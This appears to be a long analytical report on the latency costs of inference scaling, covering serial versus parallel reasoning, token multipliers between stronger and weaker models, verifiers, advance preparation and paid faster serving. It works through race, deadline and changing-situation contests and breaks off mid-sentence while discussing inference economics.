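# Latency costs of inference scaling in time-critical contests

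## How longer reasoning and more attempts cost time

A large language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is roughly a short word or part of one. The computation used each time a trained model runs on a task is called inference compute. Using more of it, through longer reasoning or more attempts, usually improves the results, and this practice is known as inference scaling. It often also increases latency, the wall-clock time from when information arrives to when a usable answer or action is ready.

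The wait may matter to a competitor even if it doesn't matter to someone working alone. A trading firm, criminal group or state that has only the second-best model but a great deal of computing power may be able to match the best model's answers by running its own model for longer. Whether those answers arrive soon enough depends on how much more work the weaker model needs, how much of that work can be done in parallel, and what the contest rewards.

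Inference scaling became a common product feature with reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI announced the first, o1, in September 2024. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) reports that an ordinary model of similar scale would have needed ten times more training compute to match a reasoning model on certain science and mathematics tests.

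Longer reasoning of this kind is serial scaling, in which each step depends on the last. An agent that runs a program, reads the error message and tries a correction is also working serially. Parallel scaling spreads the extra computation over attempts that run at the same time on many instances (running copies) of the model. A verifier, which can be a test, a program, another model or a person, picks the good answer. Parallel attempts add little waiting if there is enough hardware to run them. Serial steps can't run at the same time, so the speed at which a model produces tokens limits how much it can reason in a given time. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also makes this point.

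### What the waiting consists of

Four quantities make up the latency of an AI system that has to act:

latency = time to first token + (serial tokens ÷ output speed) + tool and action time + human approval

The time to first token covers the trip across the network, any queue at the data centre, and the reading of the input. Reading is fast because the hardware processes input tokens in parallel. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, measured the time to first token for several 2026 models with reasoning switched off. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol took about 1.3 seconds to begin its reply to an input of 50,000 tokens and 17.4 seconds for one of 850,000. GPT-6.1 Sol took 2.3 and 15.1 seconds for the same input lengths. These delays matter little in a contest that lasts hours, but in one that lasts seconds, a party that gives its model a very long file to read may lose before the model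 starts to reply.

The next term is usually the largest. Serial tokens are those the model must produce one after another, and output speed is the number of tokens per second that one user receives in one stream. A data centre's total output may be spread across thousands of streams, and buying more streams does not make any single one faster. The model calculates each new token from all the earlier ones, which takes a complete pass through the network. In *Rethinking Model Efficiency*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) timed reading and writing on a single Nvidia H100 chip. A model with 8 billion parameters needed 0.12 seconds to take in an image and a question totalling 1,536 tokens and start its reply. With shorter inputs, it needed about 2.7 seconds to write 128 tokens and 10.5 seconds to write 512.

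The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis changed its definition of output speed on 3 November 2026. According to its *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology*, the firm now divides the number of tokens by the full duration of a request, including the wait for the first token. Anyone who uses this figure in the formula should leave out the first term, which would count the wait a second time. The firm also reports a "time to first answer token", which for a reasoning model includes all the reasoning before the answer and can run to minutes.

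Tool and action time is the time taken by work outside the model, such as compiling a program, retrieving a database record or driving a vehicle to a location. Artificial Analysis leaves this time out of its figures, so an agent in use will take longer than those figures. More computing power for the model does not shorten a tool call, but a model that needs more steps makes more calls. In July 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on long office projects. Kimi K3 averaged 83 turns and 120,000 output tokens per task, compared with 54 turns and 42,000 tokens for the earlier Kimi K2.6. A task took 56.4 minutes on average, about 2.5 times as long as with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The firm attributed the delay to a combination of the number of turns, the number of tokens and a slow service.

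Token counts alone can be a misleading guide to response time. *FinRetrieval* (2026), a benchmark in which agents look up financial data, compared response times with reasoning on and off. Reasoning raised the median from 9.9 to 31.2 seconds for OpenAI's agent, a factor of 3.2, and by a factor of about 1.2 for Anthropic's and Google's agents. Recorded token use rose by at most a fifth for each agent. Companies count reasoning tokens differently, which may explain part of the discrepancy, but timing a system is a better way to plan for a contest than counting its tokens.

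The last term is human approval, the time a person takes to read the proposal, perhaps consult others, and decide. Extra inference compute does not shorten this time, and may lengthen it by producing a longer document to check.

The effect of the second term is clear when one model runs at several settings. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has five levels of reasoning effort. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* gives results for each level on the firm's Intelligence Index, which combines tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge.

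| Effort | Index score | Minutes per task | Seconds to first answer token | Output tokens for the whole index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 3.1 | 3 | 10.3 million |
| Medium | 52 | 6.6 | 6 | 18.2 million |
| High | 55 | 8.0 | 37 | 25.6 million |
| Extra high | 55 | 9.4 | 97 | 32.3 million |
| Maximum | 57 | 19.2 | 200 | 54.3 million |

Output speed stays between 45 and 49 tokens per second throughout, so nearly all the added time comes from added tokens. Artificial Analysis calculates the times by dividing tokens per task by output speed, according to its *Benchmarking Methodology*, rather than measuring them directly. Going from low to medium effort adds 3.5 minutes and nine points, while going from extra high to maximum adds almost ten minutes and two points.

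### How many more tokens the weaker model needs

The token multiplier is how many times more tokens the weaker model needs to match the stronger model's quality. It assumes that quality varies with the token budget, which can't be seen from a single benchmark score. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, criticizes single scores for this reason and, in *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, proposes plotting each model's performance against the compute it uses. On this chart, the multiplier is the horizontal gap between two models' curves at a chosen score. It can be small for scores that are easy to reach and large for harder ones, and there are some scores the weaker model never reaches.

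Later authors usually start from a 2023 estimate by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson that cutting training compute by a factor of 10 takes 10 to 100 times more inference compute. The estimate was not specifically about reasoning models, which did not yet exist as products. Villalobos and Atkinson also warned that techniques and subject areas differ too much for a precise general figure, and Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* repeats the warning. The philosopher Toby Ord uses the same estimate in reverse in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), where ten times more inference compute has the same effect as 3 to 10 times more pre-training, though the gains often level off after a few factors of ten.

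Ruiloba Portilla looked for the trade-off in newer data from public evaluation runs. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, the better models in one group needed 111,300 tokens to score 70 per cent, while models with about a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla describes the gap as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 25, but the ratio of the two token counts is 14.4, or 1.16 orders of magnitude. Both values lie within the range from 2023, but the difference is considerable for anyone calculating a delay.

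The ratio of fourteen is rough. The token counts are totals for a whole run of the test, so they do not show how long any one chain of reasoning was. Each count is a point on a curve drawn through the average scores of up to ten top-scoring runs, by models from different developers and dates. The training compute for most closed models is an outside estimate. The ratio also compares tokens rather than computation, and a large model uses more computation per token than a small one. Counting tokens is an advantage in a study of delay, since waiting time depends on the number of tokens and how fast the model generates them.

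Other comparisons give different values. On a test of reasoning over long documents, Ruiloba Portilla found that models with a tenth of the training compute needed roughly ten times as many tokens. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) compares two OpenAI models on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. To get about 27 per cent of them right, o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 used about 5 million in December. That is a multiplier of almost nine after eight months of development. An actor who falls behind therefore does not keep the same handicap for good, because its next model will reach today's standard with fewer tokens, although the leader's next model will too.

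Equally strong models can use very different numbers of tokens. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 were tied on its index, though Astra used 27,000 output tokens per task and Fable used 78,000. On the firm's coding tests, Astra beat the older GPT-5.6 Sol by seven points with a third of the tokens. Because token use can differ about threefold between models of the same rank, it is risky to infer a rival's delay from its rank.

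Kimi K3.1 Pro, which anyone can download, is also slow for its score. It is the top model in Artificial Analysis' *Kimi*, where it scores 46 and takes 38.6 minutes per task. GPT-6 Astra scores 43 in 3.1 minutes and 52 in 6.6 minutes. Astra would reach 46 somewhere between those two times, so Kimi takes about 6 to 12 times as long to reach the same score. Moonshot sells a faster service for Kimi K3.1 Pro that cuts the time to 16.3 minutes.

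All these multipliers assume that the weaker model eventually succeeds, but often it does not. Ruiloba Portilla found that scores level off as token budgets grow, for models from every release period, and that in most periods the run with the most tokens did not have the best score. Models with more training compute also scored higher at every budget. According to Epoch AI, training by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success, let models do tasks that earlier models could not do with any amount of inference compute. In such cases ability decides the contest, and more time would not help the weaker model.

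The type of task matters as much as the size of the gap. OpenAI released two models on the same day, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, and trained the larger with about nine times the compute. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the same proportional increase in tokens raised the larger model's score 5.15 times as much as the smaller model's. On tau2-bench, which simulates customer service, the smaller model gained more. Each estimate uses only two effort settings, so the exact ratio deserves little weight, but the larger model tended to gain more on the harder benchmarks. On tasks like those, a weaker party that reasons for longer will fall further behind if its opponent does the same.

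Extra reasoning and repeated runs brought little or no improvement on *InfoOrgBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can arrange scattered information into a hierarchy. At a higher reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Terra used 12 per cent more tokens and its score changed by −1.0 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −3.0 to +0.7. Combining three runs tripled the tokens and moved the score by half a point at most. A perfect judge that chose the best of the three runs each time would have added only 4.5 points. Ord expects the largest gains from extra inference on tasks where a solution can be checked objectively, as in some mathematics and programming, and where a person would need a long time and methodical thought. Cyber tasks have some of these features, and the UK AI Security Institute has studied how token budgets affect results on them.

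A long run is a handicap only to the extent that a stronger model would have needed fewer tokens for the same job. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that a bigger job takes more tokens from any model, just as it takes a person more hours. Redwood, an AI safety research organisation, expects token use to rise in proportion to task length until a model nears the limit of its ability, after which returns drop. For work that is easy to check, it suggests that doubling the length of task a model can manage might then take eight times the compute. This is a guess, and Redwood drew its curves from invented data. If it is right, each doubling of task length would require eight times the tokens from a weaker model near its limit but only twice the tokens from a stronger model still well within its own, so the ratio of their token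 use would grow fourfold.

### From tokens to minutes

Ord discusses how many copies of a new model its developer could run. If each copy needs 100 times more inference compute to perform well, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies. Ord adds in a footnote that it may be better to think of the systems as running 100 times slower. Ord cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AI systems work at 10 to 100 times human speed, but remarks that systems that rely on inference scaling for their intelligence might end up slower than people.

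Ord calls running a hundredth as many copies and running a hundred times slower "somewhat equivalent". They are equivalent for the total amount of work done in a day, but not in a contest. An actor with fewer copies may still have enough for the one problem that matters and lose no time on it, whereas an actor with a slower system gets the answer a hundred times later. Which of the two an actor faces depends on the serial share, the fraction of the weaker model's work that cannot be done in parallel. Ord's slowdown is the worst case, in which all the work is serial.

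Suppose, for example, that the stronger model needs 4,000 serial tokens for a task and produces 50 per second, close to what GPT-6 Astra delivers. It finishes in 80 seconds. With a multiplier of 14, the weaker model needs 56,000 tokens, which takes 1,120 seconds, or nearly 19 minutes, at the same speed. A multiplier of 3 would mean four minutes, and one of 100 would mean two hours and 13 minutes. To finish in 80 seconds through speed alone, the weaker side would need a service delivering 700 tokens per second.

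The other terms of the formula don't change which side finishes first if they are equal for both. Suppose both sides also need an hour for human approval. The totals are then about 61 and 79 minutes, and the ratio between them falls from 14 to 1.3. The gap is still about 17 minutes, so the same side wins if the prize goes to whoever is first. Unequal delays can reverse the order. If one commander or manager approves in 40 minutes and another takes 70, the 30-minute difference is larger than the gap between the models.

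The example gives both models the same output speed, but large models tend to be slower per token. Dong and colleagues measured an average of 61.8 tokens per second for a model with 2 billion parameters and 47.3 for one with 8 billion from the same family, so the smaller model was 1.3 times as fast. A weaker model finishes later whenever the number of tokens it needs, relative to the stronger model, exceeds its relative speed. In their timings, the larger model wrote 128 tokens in about 2.7 seconds, while the smaller took about 4.1 seconds to write 256.

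When a modest answer is enough, a light model at low effort may deliver it soonest. In Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models*, such models have the shortest times per task, with GPT-6 Luna at 0.6 minutes and GPT-6.1 Terra at 1.1, while Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest scores at its two highest settings. When the standard is higher, the stronger model is often both faster and more successful. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, OpenAI reports 72.6 per cent for GPT-6 Astra at about 40 minutes per task, against 65.7 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol at about 75 minutes. These times come from OpenAI's own latency simulations.

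### Three kinds of contest

Whether a delay of 17 minutes matters depends on how the contest rewards time.

In a race, the first adequate action wins the whole prize. For example, if a landlord lets a flat to the first applicant with the right papers, the second applicant gets nothing, even if they were only a minute late or had a better application. In the worked example, the stronger side wins every time unless the weaker side can do enough of its work in parallel or buy enough speed. The weaker side also has a chance if the task is easy enough that a short answer is adequate, because the multiplier may then be close to one, and a light model with a high output speed can finish first.

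In a deadline contest, by contrast, an answer is worthless after a fixed moment, and finishing earlier brings no gain. When builders submit sealed bids for a contract by noon on Friday, the client opens them all together, regardless of when they arrived. With an hour to go, the weaker model in the earlier example can complete its 19 minutes of work and compete on equal terms. With ten minutes to go, it can produce only 30,000 of the 56,000 tokens it needs, and its owner has to submit whatever result it has with a little over half the work done. Computing power can make the weaker model fully equal in such a contest, provided the time left before the deadline is longer than the serial work takes.

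The third kind is a changing situation, in which an answer loses value as the facts it rests on go out of date. For example, the best road at five o'clock may be jammed at twenty past. The answer loses value gradually, at a rate that depends on how fast the facts change. If it loses half its value every 20 minutes, the stronger model's answer still has about 95 per cent of its value after 80 seconds, and the weaker model's has 52 per cent after 19 minutes. If the half-life is a day, the weaker model's answer keeps 99 per cent.

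When facts lose value quickly, the delay from longer reasoning can outweigh its benefit, even for the side with the better model. GPT-6 Astra's maximum setting takes almost ten minutes longer per task than the setting below it and scores 57 instead of 55. If facts lose half their value in 20 minutes, a ten-minute delay reduces the answer's value by about 29 per cent.

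## Running attempts in parallel and thinking in advance

The 19-minute wait in the worked example assumes that the weaker model does all its extra work in a single stream and starts only when the information arrives. A party with plenty of computing power could instead run many attempts at once, or do much of the thinking before the contest begins, and either approach may add little to the wait. If this always worked, delay would be a problem only for parties without enough chips.

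### Attempts that run side by side

In best-of-N, the model makes N independent attempts at the same problem and a scoring program keeps the one it rates highest. In majority voting, a program counts the final answers and returns the most common. According to *Latency and Token-Aware Test-Time Compute* (Huang, Damani and colleagues, 2025), latency grows only modestly with N in both cases because the attempts don't have to wait for one another. Beam search, by contrast, extends several partial solutions by one step, scores them all and drops the weakest before going on, so the attempts have to wait for one another after every step.

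If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of N succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^N. A model that solves a problem one time in five therefore has an 89 per cent chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts. *s3* (Jha, Faria and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula as the standard that a team of agents has to beat.

Ten attempts can take hardly longer than one because a chip can calculate the next token for several attempts at the same time. For each token, the chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory, which takes longer than the arithmetic that follows, and several attempts can share one fetch. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured the effect in *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling*, using s1.1-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, on MATH-500, a set of 500 school competition problems. Going from 1 to 16 attempts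 improved accuracy by nearly 10 per cent and took almost no extra time. Going to 64 added little accuracy and slowed the system slightly.

Wang and colleagues also compared voting with longer reasoning by the same model. Longer reasoning reached a similar accuracy with about a ninth of the tokens, but voting was 1.6 times faster because a single stream produced only 22.7 tokens per second. With another model, QwQ-32B, voting reached 80.1 per cent accuracy within 30 seconds, and longer reasoning took 1.4 times as long. These savings are useful but small next to a token multiplier of 14. If the factor of 1.6 carried over to the worked example, the weaker model would finish in just under 12 minutes, while the stronger one takes 80 seconds.

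In *RL for LLMs*, a lecture for a Stanford course, Noam Brown describes parallel methods as quicker than long reasoning but less efficient in their use of computation. In his example, voting raised the score of Google's Minerva model on a mathematics test from 33.6 to 50.3 per cent, but the gains flattened before 100 samples.

Extra attempts add little delay only if the chip also has memory to spare. It stores data on all the earlier tokens of every attempt, so many long attempts can fill its memory. In *Hidden States as Early Signals*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran 64 attempts per problem on one Nvidia GH200 chip with 96 gigabytes of memory, using a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters. The problems came from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition. A single chain of reasoning took 145 seconds and was right 81.3 per cent of the time. Voting over 64 attempts scored 86.7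 per cent but took 1,430 seconds, almost ten times as long. In their breakdown of the time for one attempt, about 40 per cent was spent waiting for memory.

Their method, STEP, abandons weak attempts early. A small network reads the model's internal state at the end of each reasoning step and estimates whether the attempt is heading for a correct answer. Whenever the memory is full, the system drops the attempt with the lowest average estimate. This cut the time on the AIME problems to 675 seconds and raised accuracy to 88.3 per cent. Liang and colleagues report an average time reduction of 45 to 70 per cent compared with plain voting, but the saving depends on the length of the chains, and was only 8 to 12 per cent for the same Qwen model on three tests with shorter reasoning. Even with pruning, the AIME problems took 4.7 times as long as a single chain. A party with enough chips to keep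 all 64 attempts in memory would avoid the queue, so the number of attempts its hardware can run at once matters more than the number it can start.

A vote over all the attempts has to wait for the slowest. *Latency and Cost of Multi-Agent Intelligent Tutoring at Scale* (2026) compares this to rolling three dice and keeping the highest, which gives 4.96 on average instead of 3.5 for a single die. The more the attempts vary in length, the longer the extra wait. Starting the agents and merging their results takes another 0.5 to 1.5 seconds in *EffGen* (2026), a system for small models. Wrong attempts may also run longer than correct ones. On one AIME problem, Liang and colleagues counted an average of 42,500 tokens for wrong attempts and 35,300 for correct ones. A good verifier saves time as well as improving accuracy, because the system can stop as soon as it recognises a correct answer.

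### Recognising the right answer

All of these methods need a verifier, even if it is only a program that counts votes. Coverage is the share of problems on which at least one attempt is right, but the answer a user gets also depends on whether the verifier picks a correct attempt. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) measured both coverage and selection with GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software. One attempt solved 67.0 per cent of the tasks. Eight attempts included a correct repair for 79.0 per cent, and the selector, which had no access to the hidden tests, chose a correct one for 76.4 per cent, more than three quarters of the possible gain.

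The gain disappears on other tasks. *ScaleDiag* (2026) tested how well four models could locate the right place on a computer screen. At least one of eight samples was correct 5.1 to 11.0 percentage points more often than the model's single standard answer. But picking the most central of the eight positions changed accuracy by −1.4 to +0.3 points.

Voting fails when a model's most common answer is wrong. If the model gives the right answer 30 per cent of the time and the same wrong answer 40 per cent, a vote over three attempts may come out right by luck, but a vote over a thousand will almost certainly be wrong. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) treats this as a limit on what selection can achieve, and notes that few fields have a verifier that can certify a correct answer, as there is for proofs, numerical answers with a key, and code with a test suite, although wrong code can pass a limited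 set of tests. Reward models, which learn to score answers, do not remove the problem. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) cites earlier work on mathematics and code in which both voting and reward models levelled off well below coverage.

An imperfect verifier limits accuracy however much computing power is available. Suppose that 20 per cent of a weaker model's attempts are correct and pass a test, 5 per cent are wrong but also pass, and the rest fail. If the model keeps trying until an attempt passes, the result will be right 80 per cent of the time, and allowing more attempts will not raise that figure. The weaker model therefore cannot match a stronger model that is right 85 per cent of the time on its first attempt.

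Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern on two sets of programming problems. They used each set's basic tests as the verifier and a much larger set of hidden tests to determine which programs were correct. Weaker models more often wrote programs that passed the basic tests but failed the hidden ones. Many of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts. When wrong answers carried a penalty, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and for some weak models it was zero. The models are from 2024, but the argument still applies wherever wrong answers can pass the check. It does not apply to proof checkers, which accept no false proofs.

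A weak verifier can still be useful if it has some relevant information. Sunkaraneni and colleagues prove that if a judge prefers the better of two candidates slightly more often than chance, enough independent repetitions make the choice reliable. When they gave the judge more material from the software project, using the same set of attempts by Qwen3.6-27B, its edge over chance rose from 4 to 9 percentage points and it captured 40 per cent of the possible gain, up from 24. By their formula, about 185 independent votes are enough to bring the error on one pair below 5 per cent with an edge of 9 points, and about 940 with an edge of 4. A party with many chips can collect these votes in parallel, but they won't help if the judge misreads the evidence in the same way each time.

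### How small the serial share must be

Suppose the weaker side has a perfect verifier and an unlimited number of instances. The parallel part of the work then takes a negligible time, and only the serial part counts:

time = serial share × total tokens ÷ output speed

*Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) gives the same limit for teams of agents. However many agents join, the speed-up cannot exceed one divided by the share of the work that must be done in sequence. This is a form of Amdahl's law, which Gene Amdahl proposed in 1967.

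The weaker model's total is the stronger model's token count times the token multiplier. If both models have the same output speed and the stronger one works in a single stream, they finish together when

serial share = 1 ÷ token multiplier

This is 33 per cent for a multiplier of 3, about 7 per cent for 14, and 1 per cent for 100.

In the worked example, the weaker model needs to generate 56,000 tokens at 50 tokens per second and finish in under 80 seconds. The table shows how long it takes with different serial shares. The last column adds 30 seconds for a verifier.

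| Serial share | Unlimited instances | 16 instances | Unlimited instances and a 30-second check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 56 s | 123 s | 86 s |
| 7.1% | 80 s | 145 s | 110 s |
| 10% | 112 s | 175 s | 142 s |
| 20% | 224 s | 280 s | 254 s |
| 50% | 560 s | 595 s | 590 s |

With a serial share of 5 per cent, the weaker side wins by 24 seconds, and with 10 per cent it loses by 32. To win at 5 per cent, it needs at least 45 instances and has to choose an answer within those 24 seconds. Huang and colleagues include the time for scoring candidates in their measure of latency, and that time counts in a contest too. Running a test suite may take longer than 24 seconds, and a person reading several proposals almost certainly will. If the stronger side has to run the same check, the delay cancels out, but a side whose first answer is usually right may act without checking.

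For best-of-N with attempts of equal length, the serial share is one divided by N. Twenty attempts of 2,800 tokens give the 5 per cent case, and fourteen of 4,000 tokens give the tie. The weaker model can therefore match the stronger model's time only if each of its attempts is no longer than the stronger model's single attempt. If it needs a chain of 20,000 tokens to have any chance of success, extra copies can make success more likely but can't make it come sooner.

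The calculation assumes that the stronger side does no work in parallel. If that side can do half its 4,000 tokens in parallel, it finishes in 40 seconds, and the weaker side's serial share has to fall to 3.6 per cent. A faster small model, by contrast, helps the weaker side. With 1.3 times the output speed, as in the timings by Dong and colleagues, it could tie with a serial share of 9.3 per cent.

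Few published figures show how low the serial share can go in practice. *Kimi K2.5* reports that Moonshot AI's model can direct up to 100 sub-agents, which cut the time for wide web searches by a factor of up to 4.5, to 22 per cent of the original. In the worked example, the same saving would reduce 19 minutes to just over four, which is still three times too slow. It would be enough against a rival with a multiplier of 4.5 or less. The figure is the company's best result, and the task consists largely of separate look-ups, so the serial share is probably higher on most other work.

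### Work that resists splitting

A team of agents usually has a coordinator, which divides the task, assigns the parts and merges the results. The waiting time depends on the critical path, the chain of dependent steps that takes longest. *Learning Latency-Aware Orchestration for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that speeding up an agent outside this path saves no time, although every agent adds to the cost.

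Models do not necessarily divide work well. Moonshot found that a coordinator in training tended to fall back on a single agent even when it could use many, a failure it calls serial collapse. To counter this, the company rewarded the model early in training for starting sub-agents, and measured its speed by the critical path instead of the total number of steps. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models as coordinators on eight kinds of task. Kimi K2.5 ran the most sub-agents at once, but Gemini 3 Flash, with a moderate number, saved the most time. The weakest part of the process tended to be merging the results, which happens after every other agent has finished.

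Whether a team of agents does better than a single agent can depend on the task. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure with equal computing budgets. On financial analysis, which divides into separate parts, a team with a coordinator did 80.8 per cent better than a single agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on the results of earlier ones, every kind of team did 39 to 70 per cent worse. Because the total budget was fixed, each team member could use less computation than an agent working alone. A party with spare computing power could avoid the part of the loss caused by this limit, but its agents would still have to wait for one another's results.

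Agents working in parallel can lose information when they share it. Suppose an agent has a 95 per cent chance of receiving and correctly recording each teammate's message. It then has the complete picture 86 per cent of the time in a team of four, but only 46 per cent of the time in a team of sixteen. Jha and colleagues use this calculation to explain why larger teams need more reliable communication, which training can partly provide. Their agents searched for the exit in a branching maze, where untrained agents with similar habits tend to retrace the same corridors. Agents that learned when to share findings cut repeated work by nearly half and beat best-of-N by up to 9.4 percentage points.

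Complexity theory gives a reason to expect that some tasks will never split well. In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) compare easy and hard Sudoku puzzles. Several people could fill in different squares of an easy puzzle at once, but in a hard one each square depends on the others. They call a problem parallel if it can be solved by a circuit of logic gates whose width grows no faster than a power of the input size and whose depth grows no faster than a power of the logarithm of that size. They call all other problems inherently serial. Computer scientists widely believe, but have not proved, that some efficiently solvable problems are inherently serial.

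The hypothesis is that inherently serial problems include mathematical reasoning and sequential decisions, in which each action changes the situation for the next. Liu and colleagues prove that, for certain decision problems, even choosing approximately the best action is inherently serial. They also cite experiments on mathematics tests in which one long chain of reasoning beat voting with the same number of tokens. A parallel method can guess whole sequences of steps and check them all at once, but the number of guesses grows exponentially with the length of the sequence.

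Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their argument covers only the worst case, so a parallel method may handle most cases in practice. They also note that an approximate answer may be good enough. A contestant who needs only an adequate move may therefore be able to work in parallel on steps that would have to be done in sequence to find the best one.

For an agent acting in the world, the obstacle is often more practical, because real situations can rarely be copied. In the maze experiment, every agent explored its own copy of the maze, so they could all try different doors at once. Someone haggling over a house, by contrast, can make only one opening offer to the seller, rather than trying twenty and keeping the one that gets the best reply. The buyer then has to wait for the reply, which determines what to think about next. More instances can examine each reply more thoroughly, but only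 after it arrives.

### Thinking before the question arrives

The other way to avoid the wait is to do the serial work early. *Sleep-time Compute* (Lin, Snell and colleagues, 2025) divides a problem into a context, which is available in advance, and a question, which comes later. During otherwise idle time, the model studies the context, guesses what someone might ask, and writes out inferences that may be useful. When the question arrives, the model works from these notes and needs fewer tokens to answer.

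To test the method, Lin and colleagues split existing mathematics problems in two, so that the model saw the facts first and the question later. Models that prepared needed about a fifth as many tokens after the question arrived to reach the same accuracy. More preparation raised accuracy further, by up to 13 per cent on school problems and 18 per cent on AIME problems. However, OpenAI's o1 gained little, and on the school problems, models with a large token budget after the question arrived did slightly better without the notes from their preparation. Lin and colleagues suggest that irrelevant notes may distract the model. In a more realistic test, an agent explored a software project before learning which feature to add. Preparation reduced the tokens needed after that point by a factor of about 1.5 at low budgets.

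In the worked example, a factor of five would cut the weaker model's 56,000 tokens to 11,200 and its time to 224 seconds. A factor of 1.5 would still leave it needing more than 12 minutes. If the best savings from preparation and from sub-agents could be multiplied, the weaker model would need about 50 seconds and would beat an unprepared opponent. But one figure comes from mathematics problems and the other from web searches, and each is near the top of its range. An equally well-prepared opponent would need only 16 seconds.

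Preparation is more efficient when it serves several questions. With ten questions about the same context, the average cost per question fell by a factor of up to 2.5, assuming that a token produced under time pressure costs ten times as much as one produced in advance. A party that expects many contests in the same setting can therefore justify studying it closely beforehand.

Distillation moves the thinking even earlier, into training. A developer has a model reason at length about many problems, keeps the good solutions, and trains a fast model to reach similar answers with few or no intermediate steps. Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, class this as "training-time amortization" because the benefit arrives only after a separate training run. Distillation takes no time during the contest, but a weaker party can't use it to respond to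 something learned an hour ago.

The fast model also learns the faults in its training material. Stroebl and colleagues warn that if an imperfect verifier selects the solutions, some of them will be wrong. Some tasks may also require too many sequential steps for a quick answer. Liu and colleagues argue that a network that takes only a few steps would need exponentially many parameters to solve the general case of an inherently serial problem. They cite results from the board game Hex, where more search during play helped at every level of training, and only programs that searched during play reached perfect play.

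Stored plans require the least work when a response is due. A chess player who has memorised an opening can reply at once for as long as the opponent follows it. But a complete set of plans needs a reply for every possible sequence of the opponent's choices, and three options at each of ten turns produce 59,049 sequences. In practice, a planner prepares only for the likely ones.

### When the opponent chooses the surprise

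Preparation depends on foreseeing the situation. Lin and colleagues tested this by having another language model estimate how likely each question was, given the context. They sorted the questions into five groups by this estimate, and the advantage of preparation grew as the questions became more predictable. However, the questions came from existing problem sets and nobody had chosen them to defeat the preparation, whereas an opponent in a contest has a reason to try to defeat it.

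Suppose the weaker side has stored plans for 90 per cent of the situations that normally occur. It needs 10 seconds when it has a plan and 1,120 when it does not, while its rival always needs 80. If situations arise at random, the weaker side wins nine races out of ten, even though its average time of 121 seconds is longer than its rival's. But if the rival picks the situation and knows where the gaps are, the weaker side loses every time. It would still lose every time with plans for 99 per cent of situations, because the rival could pick one from the remaining 1 per cent.

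The rival has a further advantage when it creates the surprise, because it can work out its next moves beforehand for a situation that makes the other side's preparation useless. A chess player who deliberately leaves the known opening has often studied the resulting position before the game.

This is the worst case for the side that prepares, but several things can make it less severe. The opponent may not know which plans exist, so secrecy and varied replies help protect an incomplete set of plans. Unusual moves are often unusual because they are worse, so preparing well for the strong moves can push an opponent towards weaker ones. A contestant can also study things the opponent does not control, such as the contestant's own buildings, equipment and obligations. Notes on these shorten the thinking about any move, including a new one.

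A plan may also be a holding move that is tolerable in almost any situation, such as locking the doors when any alarm goes off. It takes effect at once and gives a slow model time to work out a better response. It helps in a changing situation if it slows the change, in a deadline contest if it postpones the deadline, and in a race only if it stops the other side from taking the prize.

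## Paying for faster output from the same model

Even with parallel attempts and preparation, the model must still do some serial work after the information arrives, especially when the opponent does something unexpected. The remaining way to shorten the wait is to generate tokens faster. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each sold at least one of their models at more than one speed, and OpenAI advertised its fastest service as up to 14 times as fast as its standard one.

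### Why one model can run at several speeds

Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, estimates how long a chip needs, for each token, to fetch the model's parameters and to do the arithmetic. In the simplest case, with one chip and short inputs, the time per token is the longer of these two:

memory time = bytes per parameter × parameters ÷ memory bandwidth

arithmetic time = 2 × parameters × batch size ÷ operations per second

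Suppose a model has 70 billion parameters of one byte each and runs on an Nvidia H100, which can fetch 3.3 trillion bytes per second from memory (its memory bandwidth). The chip has to fetch all the parameters for each token a user receives, which takes 21 milliseconds, so no user can get more than about 47 tokens per second. One fetch serves every request in the batch (the requests the chip handles together), so in principle 300 users could share the chip at that speed and split the rent. If the batch size exceeds about 300, the arithmetic takes longer than the fetch and everyone's output slows down.

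In practice each user's output slows down well before that point, because the chip also has to fetch each request's stored data on earlier tokens. A large model also runs on many chips, which exchange results several times in each layer, and the amount they exchange grows with the batch. A company that wants to sell faster output therefore has to run smaller batches, so each customer pays for a larger share of the hardware.

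Adding chips helps only up to a point. Each chip then has fewer parameters to fetch, but the chips spend longer waiting for one another. For large models, Erdil finds that the shortest possible time per token is roughly proportional to

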